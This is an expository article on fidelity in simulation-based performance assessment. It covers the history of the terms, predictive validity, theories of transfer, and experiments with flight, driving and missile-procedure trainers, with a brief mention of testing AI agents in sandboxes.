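# Physical and psychological fidelity in simulation-based performance assessment

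## What fidelity means and what a simulated test is meant to predict

A simulation-based performance assessment is a test in which someone performs a simulated job task while an examiner scores the result. Airlines test pilots this way, armies test gunners, medical schools test students on actors and manikins, and employers give applicants mock in-trays to clear. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also test software agents in sandboxes, which are contained environments with simulated or isolated systems. The examiner always wants to know how the person or agent would perform on the real task, and so has to decide how closely the simulation should resemble it. This resemblance is usually called fidelity.

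Flight training devices vary widely in fidelity and price. Airbus' *What is a Full Flight Simulator?* (2025) describes a full flight simulator as a working replica of one specific aircraft's cockpit on a multi-axis motion system, with the switches, displays and sounds that a pilot would find in the air. Frasca, a manufacturer, puts the typical price at 5 to 15 million dollars. The cheapest alternative is a plywood shell that a carpenter could build in a few days, with photographs in place of the instruments. Nothing in it moves or lights up, but a pilot can sit in it and rehearse the engine-start checklist, reaching for each switch in turn. Prophet and Boyd's *Device-Task Fidelity and Transfer of Training* (1970) evaluated two cockpit-procedures trainers that differed greatly in physical fidelity and cost.

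### Three kinds of resemblance

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real equipment in appearance, layout, sound, feel and motion. The full flight simulator has a lot of it, and the plywood cockpit has some because its photographs of the dials are all in the right places.

Functional fidelity is how closely a simulation's responses to a person's actions match those of the real system. If a pilot closes the throttle in the simulator, the engine note drops and the airspeed falls. The mock-up doesn't respond to anything the pilot does.

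Psychological fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the mental processes, pressures and incentives that produce performance on the real task. It is the hardest of the three to observe. A pilot reciting a checklist in the plywood cockpit has to recall the same steps in the same order as in the aircraft, so the mental match is good for that task, but it is poor for an engine fire at night. Even the 15-million-dollar machine may fall short for the fire, because the pilot knows that nobody will die. If the pilot's licence depends on the session, that also adds a pressure that an ordinary flight lacks.

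These resemblances vary separately. In *Specification of Training Simulator Fidelity*, a research plan for the US Army, Baum, Smith and colleagues (1982) pointed out that a simulator can depart from strict duplication along many dimensions, and that departing on one need not mean departing on another. A single scale from "low" to "high" fidelity therefore leaves out most of what an examiner needs to know.

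### How the terms arose and where authors differ

The distinction between physical and psychological fidelity goes back to the US Air Force in the 1950s and to Robert Miller, who worked at the American Institute for Research. Miller's *Method for Determining Human Engineering Design Requirements for Training Equipment* (1953) set out a procedure for the people who specify such equipment. His longer report, *Psychological Considerations In The Design Of Training Equipment* (1954), discusses the degree of physical simulation in relation to the trainee's stage of learning and has separate headings for scoring and the measurement of proficiency. Baum and colleagues credit Miller with the term "engineering fidelity", the degree to which a trainer duplicates the physical, functional and environmental conditions of the real equipment. They trace "psychological fidelity" to the psychologist Robert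 Gagné, who used it in 1954 to mean the trainee's perception that the device is realistic.

Miller had an economic reason for wanting the degree of simulation settled. He supposed that a device's cost rises more and more steeply with fidelity, while its training value follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. Beyond some point, then, each extra dollar spent on realism adds very little training value. According to Baum and colleagues, no experiment or field data had substantiated this hypothesis by 1982.

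Buyers need to know what fidelity means to decide how much of it they need, but by 1980 inconsistent terminology made this difficult. In *Simulator Fidelity*, a review for the US Army Research Institute, Hays (1980) compared the usage of fourteen authors, manuals and manufacturers and found that they gave the same concept different names and used the same name for different concepts. For example, some authors used "functional fidelity" to refer to the equipment's stimuli and response options, while others used it for all the stimulus conditions, including appearance. The motion of a driving trainer could therefore count as functional fidelity under one author's definition and physical fidelity under another's.

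Writers agreed less on the meaning of "psychological fidelity". Kinkade and Wheaton defined it in 1972 as the trainee's impression that the device duplicates the real thing, in a three-part scheme that Hays calls one of the most frequently cited. Freda defined it in 1979 as the representation of the equipment's information-processing demands. Hughes Aircraft, in a design for an Army maintenance trainer, defined it as how fully the device exercises the mental skills of the job. In a symposium paper at the American Psychological Association's 1978 meeting, printed in Erwin's *Psychological Fidelity in Simulated Work Environments* (1978), W. Guy Matheny proposed that two systems match psychologically when they draw the same behaviour from the operator under the same circumstances. He argued that an observer should measure this at the controls, by recording what the pilot does with the stick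 and not the aircraft's altitude and airspeed, which the pilot and machine produce together.

Hays proposed to clear up the confusion by removing psychology from the definition. Fidelity would mean only the physical and functional similarity between the simulator and the equipment. Psychologists already had words such as "perception" and "learning" for what goes on in the trainee. Nine years later, Hays and Singer kept the two dimensions in their textbook but broadened what they compare. Their 1989 definition, as quoted in *Simulation in Health Professional Education*, compares the training situation with the operational situation. A situation includes more than equipment, so this definition allowed back some of what Hays had excluded.

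In 2004, the organisational psychologists Steve Kozlowski and Richard DeShon made psychological fidelity the starting point of simulation design. They defined it as the extent to which a synthetic environment prompts the psychological processes that underlie performance in the real setting. On this view, a simple computer task can have more psychological fidelity than an elaborate replica.

Medicine has added its own sense of psychological fidelity. *The How When Why of High Fidelity Simulation* (2023), an article in the online clinical reference StatPearls, uses the term to mean that an exercise arouses the same emotions as the real event would. The article also criticises the use of "high-fidelity simulation" to mean a computerised full-body manikin, regardless of how realistic the exercise around it is.

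"Psychological fidelity" can refer to a feeling of realism, to mental work, to behaviour or to emotion, and a simulation can have one without the others. The checklist drill in the plywood cockpit, for example, involves the right mental work but no emotion. Kozlowski and DeShon's sense is the most useful for a test, provided it includes the stakes and pressures under which people work. Whether a candidate finds the device convincing is better treated separately, as what psychologists call face validity. Much of the remaining confusion goes away if writers use the wording Baum and colleagues recommended: fidelity of X, relative to Y, as measured by procedure Z.

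### Training and assessment

A training device is meant to change the person who uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have some trainees practise on the device and others practise on something else or not at all, then compare the groups on the real task. The effect of practice in one setting on later performance in another is called transfer of training, and psychologists have several theories of what produces it.

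A test is meant to provide information and, unlike training, need not change anyone. The evidence for it is also different. Everyone takes the same test, and the researcher later checks whether the people with high scores do better work. Matheny noted this difference in 1978, in the paper that Erwin published. He observed that simulators are used to select and classify people as well as to train them, and that a transfer experiment seemed to him to answer a different question from the one about fidelity.

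Success at training does not imply success at predicting performance, or vice versa. Suppose a hundred trainees practise landings in a simulator and each then lands the aircraft ten per cent more accurately. The simulator works as a training device, but we still do not know whether the trainee with the highest simulator score will land the aircraft best, because an equal gain for all does not change their ranking.

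Some features that make a simulator good for training spoil it as a test. Hays lists advantages that simulators have over real equipment, including prompts, immediate feedback and difficulty that adjusts to the trainee. When difficulty adjusts, strong and weak candidates succeed about equally often, so their success rates hardly distinguish them. Prompts make the score partly a measure of how well a person follows prompts. With the plywood cockpit, nearly everyone knows the checklist after an hour or two, so scores barely differ and can predict little.

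A test can predict performance without being useful for training. A spatial reasoning test, for example, may sort flying school applicants fairly well even if an afternoon of practice on it doesn't improve their flying. Realism that hinders training may also be useful in assessment. Hays cites an Air Force study in which simulators with motion in all six directions gave novices too much information and interfered with their learning. An examiner of qualified pilots might want that motion, since the pilots will have to cope with it in the air.

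### Criterion, predictive validity and reliability

A test's criterion is the measure of real-world performance that it should predict. This might be a supervisor's rating after a year, hits on a live firing range, or complications per hundred operations. An examiner who picks a poor criterion can end up with a test that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

Predictive validity is how strongly test scores relate to the criterion. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, written *r*, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. A correlation is easier to picture when converted to a probability. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly drawn candidates also performs better on the job is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

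| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer | Average performance of the top tenth of scorers, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of variance in performance that goes with test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.53 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 1.05 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.58 | 81% |

The last column, which is *r* squared, understates how useful a correlation of 0.3 is to an organisation that chooses many people from many applicants. The benefit of choosing the top scorers grows in proportion to *r* itself, so a test at 0.3 gives half the benefit of a test at 0.6. The low *r* squared is less misleading when the test is used to judge one individual. At 0.3 the typical error in predicting a person's performance is still 95 per cent of what it would be with no test, and at 0.6 it is 80 per cent.

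Reliability is how consistent scores are when the test is repeated or its tasks are changed. If a candidate passes on Tuesday and fails on Thursday without having learned or forgotten anything, the test is unreliable. Random error in the scores weakens their correlation with any other measure, and so does random error in the criterion, for instance when an examiner judges a pilot on a single flight. Low reliability therefore limits how high predictive validity can be. High reliability does not guarantee predictive validity, because a test can consistently measure something that does not predict flying skill, such as body weight.

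### Absolute and relative agreement

A correlation also does not show whether simulated scores are too high or too low overall. If a simulator raises everyone's score by thirty points, the correlation with real performance does not change. Research on driving simulators distinguishes absolute validity from relative validity, as Blaauw (1982) did in *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*. Validity is absolute when the simulated and real scores are equal, and relative when they put people, systems or conditions in the same order.

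Blaauw had experienced and inexperienced drivers maintain their speed and lane position in a simulator that did not move and in an instrumented car on a straight road. For speed control, the simulator showed both absolute and relative agreement with the car. For steering, the agreement was only relative, which Blaauw attributed to the lack of any physical sensation of sideways motion. The simulator distinguished experienced drivers from beginners more sharply than the car did. This suggests that a controlled simulation can reveal differences that are less clear on the road, though it does not establish that simulator scores predict how well a given person will drive.

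A simulation can rank systems correctly and still overstate how well they perform. In an invented example, three systems (robots or software agents) succeed on 80, 60 and 40 per cent of tasks in simulation and on 50, 40 and 20 per cent in reality. The correlation is 0.98, and the order is the same, so a buyer who wants the best of the three can choose correctly from the simulation alone. But a buyer who needs a success rate of at least 55 per cent would approve the first two systems, and both would fall short in reality. No fixed subtraction or multiplier would correct the simulated scores, because they fall by 30, 20 and 20 points, and the real scores are 63, 67 and 50 per cent of the simulated ones. The matching order is also weak evidence with only three systems, because two unrelated rankings of three agree by chance one time in six.

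Validation studies of driving simulators give mixed results. A survey from the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Driving simulator validity*, found that mid-level simulators generally achieved absolute validity for drivers' choice of route but only relative validity for speed and steering. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, reviewed 44 direct comparisons of simulated and on-road driving. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them, and its results were not valid in a third. They found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's realism and its validity.

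Getting two simulators to agree with each other is much easier than getting either to agree with real driving. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy gave thirty licensed drivers a half-hour road test with a professional assessor and also tested them in two simulators that ran identical software. One simulator had a full-sized car, and the other was a desk with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Both presented the same seven situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The two simulators gave largely equal scores, so the car body added little. But simulator performance had little relation to the errors the assessor recorded on the road, even though the assessor's marking was reliable.

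With only thirty drivers, any single comparison would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in three, though it would almost always detect one of 0.6. The study is therefore evidence against strong prediction but does not rule out modest prediction. Groeger and Murphy explain the result by arguing that driving consists of many largely separate skills. Even within the simulators, a driver's performance in one situation only weakly predicted performance in another. The assessor marked mirrors, signalling and right of way, while the simulators recorded measures such as speed, lane position and reaction time. The simulators and the road test thus sampled different parts of driving, and a better replica of the car would not have changed that.

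### Whether to keep the word

In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) concluded that the term "fidelity" does more harm than good and proposed that teachers in the health professions abandon it. Their colleagues usually took it to mean how far a simulator looks, feels and acts like a human patient, but several experiments had found that this made no apparent difference to how effective the teaching was. They recommended replacing the term with "physical resemblance", for how the simulator looks and feels, and "functional task alignment", for how well it corresponds to the setting in which learners will apply the skill. They wanted designers to focus on functional task alignment and on learners' engagement and willingness to suspend disbelief.

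Grierson replied in the same year that the concept is still needed. He accepted most of the complaint, agreeing that medical educators had come to use "highly realistic" to mean "looks like the real setting", with little regard for which features matter to the skill involved. But fidelity in its classical sense is the degree of faithfulness between two things, and he saw no way to explain why a simulation prepares anyone for clinical work without a concept like this. He proposed redefining fidelity in terms of the information processing that underlies human performance, so that a faithful simulation demands the same processing as the real task.

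The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since both want appearance to matter less and the demands of the task to matter more. Grierson has the stronger argument about tests, because a score in one setting is evidence about performance in another only if the two settings are alike in some respect, and functional alignment leaves out pressure and incentives. The evidence of Hamstra and colleagues also comes entirely from teaching. If students learn as much from a cheap model as from an expensive manikin, a school can save money on lessons, but its examiners still do not know which would better identify the students who will do well with patients.

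## Theories of which resemblances matter

No simulation copies everything, so whoever builds a test must choose what to copy. Since 1901, psychologists have proposed several theories of which resemblances matter. These theories differ on whether an examiner should spend more on equipment or on choosing cases.

### Identical elements

Around 1900 many educators believed that studying Latin and geometry strengthened the mind in general, as lifting weights strengthens an arm. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They had people practise marking every word containing both an *e* and an *s* on a printed page, and tested them before and after on marking other words. In a companion experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles a thousand times or more and were told the right answer after each guess. They became good at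 this, but nearly all improved less on other shapes than on rectangles like those they had practised.

The two psychologists concluded that practice at one task improves another only when the tasks share identical elements. Thorndike gave the example that learning to add helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. He defined an element as a mental process with the same underlying brain-cell activity in both tasks.

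Nobody could observe such a thing, and buyers of training equipment needed something they could count. According to the National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training for performance, readers usually took the elements to be connections between stimuli and responses. On that reading, a cockpit's dials and levers supply the elements, and the safest way to share them all is to copy the cockpit. The theory does imply that a perfect copy would give perfect transfer. But real buyers are choosing among imperfect copies, and the theory does not imply that the best of these is the one that looks most like the original.

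The theory cannot be proved wrong if researchers identify the shared elements only after seeing whether transfer occurs. Singley and Anderson avoided this circularity in 1989 by listing the elements first. They wrote 107 rules that could simulate the use of three computer text editors. Some rules applied to all three editors and some to only one. They then taught people the editors in different orders. The more of the second editor's rules people already knew, the faster they learned it.

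Two other experiments described by the National Academies suggest that appearance is a poor guide to which elements two tasks share. MacKay (1982) had English-German bilinguals repeat a sentence twelve times at top speed, until it took them about two seconds. They then said it in the other language just as fast, although the mouth movements were quite different. Logan and Klapp (1992) had people judge whether letter sums such as A + 2 = D were correct, for twelve sessions of nearly 500 trials each. At first, each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to their response time, and by the end it added only 45. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters, the added time rose almost to its starting level. The task looked the same, but people had apparently memorised the answers to particular sums, which didn't help them with new letters.

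These theories all concern learning, but in 1901 Thorndike and Woodworth also noted that two abilities may be correlated because both depend on the same inborn capacities.

### When a near-copy does harm

*The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning* (Charles Osgood, 1949) separated the similarity of stimuli from the similarity of responses. Much of its evidence came from experiments in which people learned a list of paired items, often nonsense syllables, and then a second list. The first list helped people learn the second when the responses stayed the same and the stimuli changed, and it helped more when the stimuli were more alike. It interfered when the stimuli stayed the same and the responses changed. If the two responses were unrelated, the interference grew as the stimuli became more alike. The responses made no difference if the stimuli had nothing in common.

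A simulator might look exactly like an aircraft's cockpit but require the pilot to push down a lever that he would pull up in the aircraft. In the aircraft, the familiar sight of the lever would then prompt the practised movement, which is the wrong one. On Osgood's account, a pilot who trained in this replica would do worse with the real lever than one who trained on a bare panel that looked nothing like the aircraft. If reversal errors were equally common after both kinds of training, the account would be wrong.

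The same reasoning suggests a problem for tests, though Osgood did not discuss them. Candidates with the most hours in the real aircraft have the strongest habit of pulling the lever up, so they may make the most errors in the replica and do worse than beginners who have no such habit. This prediction is uncertain because Osgood admitted that the part of his scheme dealing with directly opposed responses was hypothetical, and because a pilot can prepare for a reversed lever in a way that people do not prepare for a nonsense syllable. An examiner can easily check for the problem by first giving the test to known experts and novices.

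### Representative design

Osgood's account deals with one stimulus and one response at a time. The psychologist Egon Brunswik was more interested in how the things people perceive occur together. He set out his method in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956).

*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains Brunswik's idea of representative design with the example of a judge who has to guess whether a defendant will abscond on bail. The defendant's age, offence and community ties are cues, none fully reliable. Some cues tend to occur together, so a judge who doesn't know about the defendant's community ties may be able to use age instead. Brunswik held that people learn from experience how far to trust each cue and which cues can stand in for others. An experiment or test should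 therefore present cues with the values, frequencies and correlations they have in the real setting. In 1944, Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student through her day for four weeks and stop her at 180 random moments to ask the size of whatever she was looking at.

Most experimenters instead combined every level of each cue with every level of the others equally often, so that the cues no longer correlated. An invented example shows how this can affect a test. Anna and Ben are nurses who decide which patients need urgent treatment. In their clinic, these are always the patients with low blood pressure, who nearly always look grey and sweaty too. Anna goes by looks, which takes her two seconds. Ben measures the pressure but misreads the cuff one time in five. An examiner then writes a test in which blood pressure and appearance vary independently.

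| Patient's signs | Per 100 patients in the clinic | Per 100 patients in the test | Anna's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey and sweaty, low pressure | 48 | 25 | Right |
| Neither sign | 48 | 25 | Right |
| Grey and sweaty only | 2 | 25 | Wrong |
| Low pressure only | 2 | 25 | Wrong |

Each sign appears in half the test patients, as it does in the clinic, and every patient could exist. But the correlation between the signs is 0.92 in the clinic and zero in the test. Anna judges 96 per cent of patients correctly in the clinic and 50 per cent in the test, which is chance. Ben scores about 80 per cent in both, so the test ranks the worse nurse first, and better actors and make-up would not change either score.

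The examiner can correct the result by weighting each kind of patient by its real frequency, which brings Anna back to 96. The same weighting allows a pilot's test to include engine fires, which a random sample of flights would hardly ever contain. It works only if candidates treat the rare cases as they would at work. After a dozen healthy-looking patients with low blood pressure, Anna may well start checking blood pressure when she otherwise wouldn't.

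If Brunswik was right, a test with representative cases should predict performance better than an equally lifelike test with hand-picked or artificially combined ones. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers often ask people general-knowledge questions, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and then ask how sure they are. A sensible person may wrongly choose Atlanta because it has one of the world's busiest airports, and cities with such airports tend to be larger. In an experiment by Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), people answered 71.7 per cent of questions comparing randomly drawn German cities correctly, and their average confidence was 70.8 per cent. On questions that experimenters had selected, they got 52.9 per cent right and their average confidence was 66.7 per cent.

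The selected questions also covered other subjects, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. But a later review of 130 data sets by Juslin, Winman and Olsson found that overconfidence almost disappeared when the questions were representative, even after allowing for difficulty. The choice of questions can evidently make competent people look worse than they are. These studies compare averages, though, so they do not show that representative questions rank people more accurately.

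Dhami and colleagues also found nine studies that compared how people weigh cues in representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them reported differences. In one, livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues when they judged pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they judged photographs. This result is weaker than it looks, because each expert judged 64 pigs on paper and only eight in photographs, and an analysis of eight cases can hardly detect more than a cue or two.

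Representative design is also hard to carry out. The examiner has to decide which population of cases to sample, and a sample of all flights would make a very different test from a sample of flights on which something went wrong. Even Brunswik's followers often fail to achieve it. Of 42 studies in his tradition that used invented cases, 33 combined the cues in every possible way, and none of those 33 removed the unrealistic combinations.

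### Samples of work

Employers long chose staff with tests of intelligence and personality that looked nothing like the job. In *Signs, Samples, and Criteria* (1968), the industrial psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell called the results of such tests signs, because they indicate a trait that the employer hopes will lead to good work. They recommended using samples of behaviour similar to what the job requires, such as ten minutes of typing for a typist instead of a questionnaire about carefulness. Their theory of behavioural consistency holds that people tend to keep acting as they have in similar circumstances, so an employer can predict their work without identifying the trait behind it.

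Asher and Sciarrino, in *Realistic Work Sample Tests* (1974), treated this as a matter of degree. Their theory of point-to-point correspondence holds that a test predicts better the more features it shares with the job. The theory is close to identical elements applied to prediction, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to decide what counts as a point. Employers should build replicas if every visible feature counts, but a typing test in a corridor loses very little predictive value if only the worker's actions count. The second reading fits Groeger and Murphy's driving study, in which the simulators and the road test scored different actions.

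Work samples might instead predict job performance because they partly measure general ability. Quick learners tend to do well at most jobs, and a typing test partly measures how quickly someone learned to type. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give the typing test to both typists and salespeople. If point-to-point correspondence explains the prediction, test scores should correlate with job performance much less among the salespeople, whereas if general ability explains it, the correlation should be about the same in both groups.

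Behavioural consistency is also of little use when applicants are new to the work. Someone who has never typed has no typing to sample, and a typing test reflects their past opportunity more than how good a typist they would become.

### Action fidelity

Stoffregen, Bardy and colleagues (2003) argue in *On the nature and evaluation of fidelity in virtual environments* that, with rare exceptions, a simulator cannot give the senses the same stimulation as the real system, and that users can detect the difference. For instance, a flight simulator on legs a few metres long cannot keep accelerating as an aircraft does on a runway, so it tilts the pilot backwards to imitate the push of the seat.

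Stoffregen's group therefore distinguished how real a simulation feels from its action fidelity, which is how closely people's behaviour in it matches their behaviour in the real system. They wanted evaluators to compare behaviour in the two settings. Matheny had proposed much the same thing in 1978, suggesting that evaluators record what the pilot does with the stick. Comparing behaviour can reveal differences that a questionnaire about realism would miss. For example, Vine and colleagues (2014) tracked expert surgeons' eyes and found that they shifted their gaze more often, and rested it for less time, in a real operation than in a virtual one.

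If simulators need only elicit the same behaviour as the real task, a pilot's simulator score should predict performance in the aircraft when the control movements match, even if the simulator doesn't feel real to the pilot. It would count against this view if simulators that felt more real gave better predictions than others that elicited equally realistic behaviour.

Action fidelity helps check a simulator but gives a designer little idea of what to build. Measuring it also requires records of the real task, which are scarce for the emergencies that examiners care about most. For a test, matching average performance is not enough. If half the pilots brake harder in the simulator than on the runway and the other half brake more gently, the averages can agree even though the simulator's ranking of the pilots is useless.

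### Where the theories disagree

Two tests could assess how airline captains handle engine fires. The plain one runs on a laptop and shows instrument readings, with false alarms as common as they are in service. The captain has a few seconds to decide whether to shut down an engine, and which one. The lifelike test uses a full flight simulator with noise and smoke, but every alarm signals a fire in the left engine, and an instructor announces it in advance.

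Anyone who takes identical elements to mean equipment, or who counts points of correspondence by eye, should expect the simulator to predict better. On Thorndike's own definition, the laptop has the advantage if working out what has gone wrong is most of the mental work. Brunswik would have objected to the simulator because a captain can score full marks by shutting down the left engine without looking at any instrument. On Osgood's account, the familiar cockpit may also slow careful captains by prompting them to check the readings first, as they would in the air. Wernimont and Campbell would favor the simulator if the criterion were carrying out the drill and the laptop if it were choosing the engine, because each gives the better sample of that behavior.

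A fair experiment would separate realism from decisions by using four tests: a plain and a lifelike version, each with and without the decisions. Researchers would then compare each set of scores with the captains' later performance. Comparing even two tests would require many captains. If one test correlated 0.3 with later performance, the other 0.5, and the two tests 0.4 with each other, about 190 captains would have to take both for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

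## Training experiments in aviation and the military

Airlines and armed forces have mostly bought simulators for training, so most of their experiments on fidelity measure learning. The results depend heavily on the task and the instructor.

### Measuring transfer

In the simplest transfer experiment, one group practises in a device and then moves to the real vehicle, while a control group starts in the vehicle. Researchers measure how long each group takes there to reach the same standard. Suppose the control group needs 10 hours in the aircraft, and a group that first spent 5 hours in a simulator needs 7. Percent transfer is the saving as a share of the control group's hours:

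percent transfer = 100 × (10 − 7) / 10 = 30%

The transfer effectiveness ratio is the saving per hour spent in the simulator:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (10 − 7) / 5 = 0.6

Percent transfer does not account for simulator time. If the same saving had taken 20 simulator hours, percent transfer would still be 30%, but the ratio would fall to 0.15. Both measures are negative if simulator practice makes people slower to learn the real aircraft, as Osgood's reversed lever might. At a ratio of 0.6, simulator training saves money if a simulator hour costs less than 60% as much as an aircraft hour.

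The ratio usually falls as simulator hours accumulate. Noble (2002), in *The Relationship Between Fidelity and Learning in Aviation Training and Assessment*, reprints the results of an experiment by Povenmire and Roscoe (1973) with 65 beginners learning to fly a Piper Cherokee. Three groups also trained for 3, 7 or 11 hours in the Link GAT-1, a simple ground trainer.

| Hours in the trainer | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours of those who passed | Percent transfer | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Aircraft hours saved by each extra trainer hour |
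|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 11% | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 16% | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer each saved about an hour and three-quarters of flying, and the last four each saved about ten minutes. If an hour in the trainer cost a fifth as much as an hour in the aircraft, those last four hours would have cost more than they saved.

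These averages leave out the students who failed, including 7 of the 17 with the most trainer time, and this exclusion may account for part of the saving. Povenmire and Roscoe also calculated the hours students needed to reach a fixed score on a flying scale. The savings were similar, at 4.6, 6.2 and 7.2 hours, but students varied so much that these savings could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.29).

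Noble infers from the falling returns that low-fidelity devices become less useful as pilots improve. But the experiment used only one device, so it cannot show whether a more realistic trainer would have kept saving hours, and it does not test Miller's hypothesis that returns diminish as fidelity rises.

To test the effect of a single feature, such as motion, researchers train one group in a simulator that has it and another in a simulator that lacks it. Both groups then take a test, either in the aircraft (a true-transfer experiment) or in a simulator that stands in for it (a quasi-transfer experiment). Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, found 26 experiments on aeroplane simulators published from 2004 to 2018, of which 16 were quasi-transfer experiments. Testing in a simulator is cheaper and safer, but researchers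 must assume that performance there matches performance in the air.

### Learning procedures from paper and plywood

Cheap devices have produced their strongest results in teaching procedures, which are fixed lists of steps. Prophet and Boyd taught the cockpit procedures of a twin-engine turboprop to three groups of students. One group used a computerised trainer, another used an inexpensive mock-up of the cockpit, and a control group learned entirely in the aircraft. Both devices reduced errors and training time in the aircraft, and their effects did not differ significantly.

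An earlier experiment, by Dougherty, Houston and Nicklas (1957), used the SNJ, a military training aircraft. *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) reports that pilots who had practised in a full simulator or a procedures trainer at first did better in the aircraft than pilots who had used a photographic mock-up, but that the gap was negligible by the sixth trial in the air. Later authors have cited the experiment both for and against expensive equipment, and which view it supports depends on whether the first few flights matter.

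In the most thorough of these studies, *Functional and Appearance Fidelity of Training Devices for Fixed-Procedures Tasks*, Cox, Wood and colleagues (1965) taught soldiers a 92-step control-panel sequence for preparing and firing Nike Hercules air-defence missiles. The soldiers had never worked with the system. They trained in groups of five for about three hours, each performing the sequence twice and watching it eight times. That afternoon each man took a test on a fully working replica of the panel, and his score was the number of steps he got right.

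| Training device | Men | Average score out of 92 | Estimated cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working replica | 20 | 85.8 | $3,000 |
| Replica without power, switches movable | 20 | 85.9 | $1,000 |
| Replica without power, switches fixed | 20 | 82.4 | $1,000 |
| Full-size photograph | 20 | 83.7 | $100 |
| Full-size line drawing | 20 | 82.0 | $75 |

None of these differences was significant. In further experiments with 15 men per group, a cardboard panel and a five-by-seven-inch drawing also worked. Cox and colleagues concluded that a line drawing teaches a fixed procedure as well as a working panel does.

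The laboratory results alone are too imprecise to support that conclusion. A rough calculation from the individual scores puts the true difference between the working replica and the drawing somewhere between 10 steps against the drawing and 3 in its favour. A field trial gives better support. Army instructors taught 36 soldiers with the drawing and 35 with the real panel, and these soldiers expected to do the job afterwards. Those who learned from the drawing averaged 78.3 and the others 77.0. The corresponding range is from about 2 steps against the drawing to 5 in its favour, but there were only seven instructors, so differences in teaching could add to the uncertainty. The drawing groups also needed about two hours less training, though this difference could be due to chance.

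The instructors who taught with the drawing were asked whether their men were as proficient as men trained on the real panel. One said definitely not, two gave a mild no and one said yes.

The drawing worked because the instructors supplied the feedback it lacked. When a soldier touched the picture of a button, the instructor told him which light had just gone out and which had come on. The working replica showed these changes itself, so the men in the cheaper conditions still got much of its functional fidelity from the instructor. Each step was also something a trainee could already do or could learn in one attempt, such as flipping a switch, so the men only had to learn the order of the steps.

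Cox and colleagues warned against extending their conclusion to tasks that require skilled movement or decisions, and other experiments support the warning. Doozandeh (2020), in *From Surface Realism to Training Considerations*, describes two experiments by Spangenberg in which soldiers learned to take apart a machine gun. Those who watched a film of the procedure later did it faster than those who saw the same instructions as still pictures. Although taking a gun apart is also a fixed procedure, it involves hand movements that still pictures do not show.

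Experiments on instrument flying have produced conflicting results. Williges and colleagues report that Ornstein, Nichols and Flexman (1954) compared three Link trainers and found that the most realistic one gave better transfer on all 22 manoeuvres tested. Mahler and Bennett (1950) found no differences among several devices of widely varying fidelity. Wilcoxon, Davy and Webster (1954) found a difference on only one manoeuvre, recovery from unusual attitudes, which means returning a steeply banked or pitched aircraft to level flight. Williges and colleagues called the results irreconcilable because the conditions were similar.

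### Motion platforms

Researchers have studied motion more than any other physical feature of flight simulators, but few experiments isolate its effect on later flying. Neal and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Vaden and Hall of seven experiments, published from 1963 to 2000, in which separate groups trained with and without motion. Four of the seven tested pilots in an aircraft. De Winter, Dodou and Mulder (2012) conducted a broader meta-analysis, with 24 effect sizes, that also included helicopters and work published up to 2011. They examined whether the effect of motion varied with the pilots' experience, the type of task and where the final test took place.

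Where pilots are tested affects the comparison between those trained with motion and those trained without it. If the test simulator moves, the first group has already practised in those conditions, while the second meets them for the first time. Williges and colleagues note that several early studies that found motion helpful all measured the benefit in a simulator. A motion platform also moves differently from an aircraft. For example, it tilts the seat to imitate acceleration on a runway. A pilot may therefore become good at using cues that exist only in the simulator.

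The type of task matters because motion can give the pilot different information in different tasks. Manoeuvring motion results from the pilot's own actions, such as the roll that follows a turn of the controls. The pilot already expects this roll, so feeling it adds little. Disturbance motion has an outside cause, such as a gust or a failed engine. When an engine fails, the sudden swing of the aircraft may be the pilot's first warning. Motion should therefore help more when pilots practise for engine failures than when they practise turns, and an average over all tasks would hide this difference.

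Studies disagree about whether motion matters more to experienced pilots or to novices. According to Williges and colleagues, Flexman (1966) and Briggs and Wiener (1959) noted that experienced pilots often rely on what they feel rather than on their instruments, which makes motion more important to them. Noble cites Koonce (1974) as similarly concluding that motion has some importance for experts and none for novices. But Muckler, Nygaard and colleagues (1959) suggested that motion matters most early in learning, when it accompanies a view of the outside world.

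Two studies from the 1960s, by Caro and Isley and by Feddersen, suggest that simulator motion gives trainees an early advantage that soon fades as they gain flying experience. A flying school can reasonably ignore an advantage that lasts a few hours, but an examiner has less reason to, because a test may last only an hour or two. Experienced captains tested in a motionless simulator lose a cue they use every day and may still be adjusting when the test ends.

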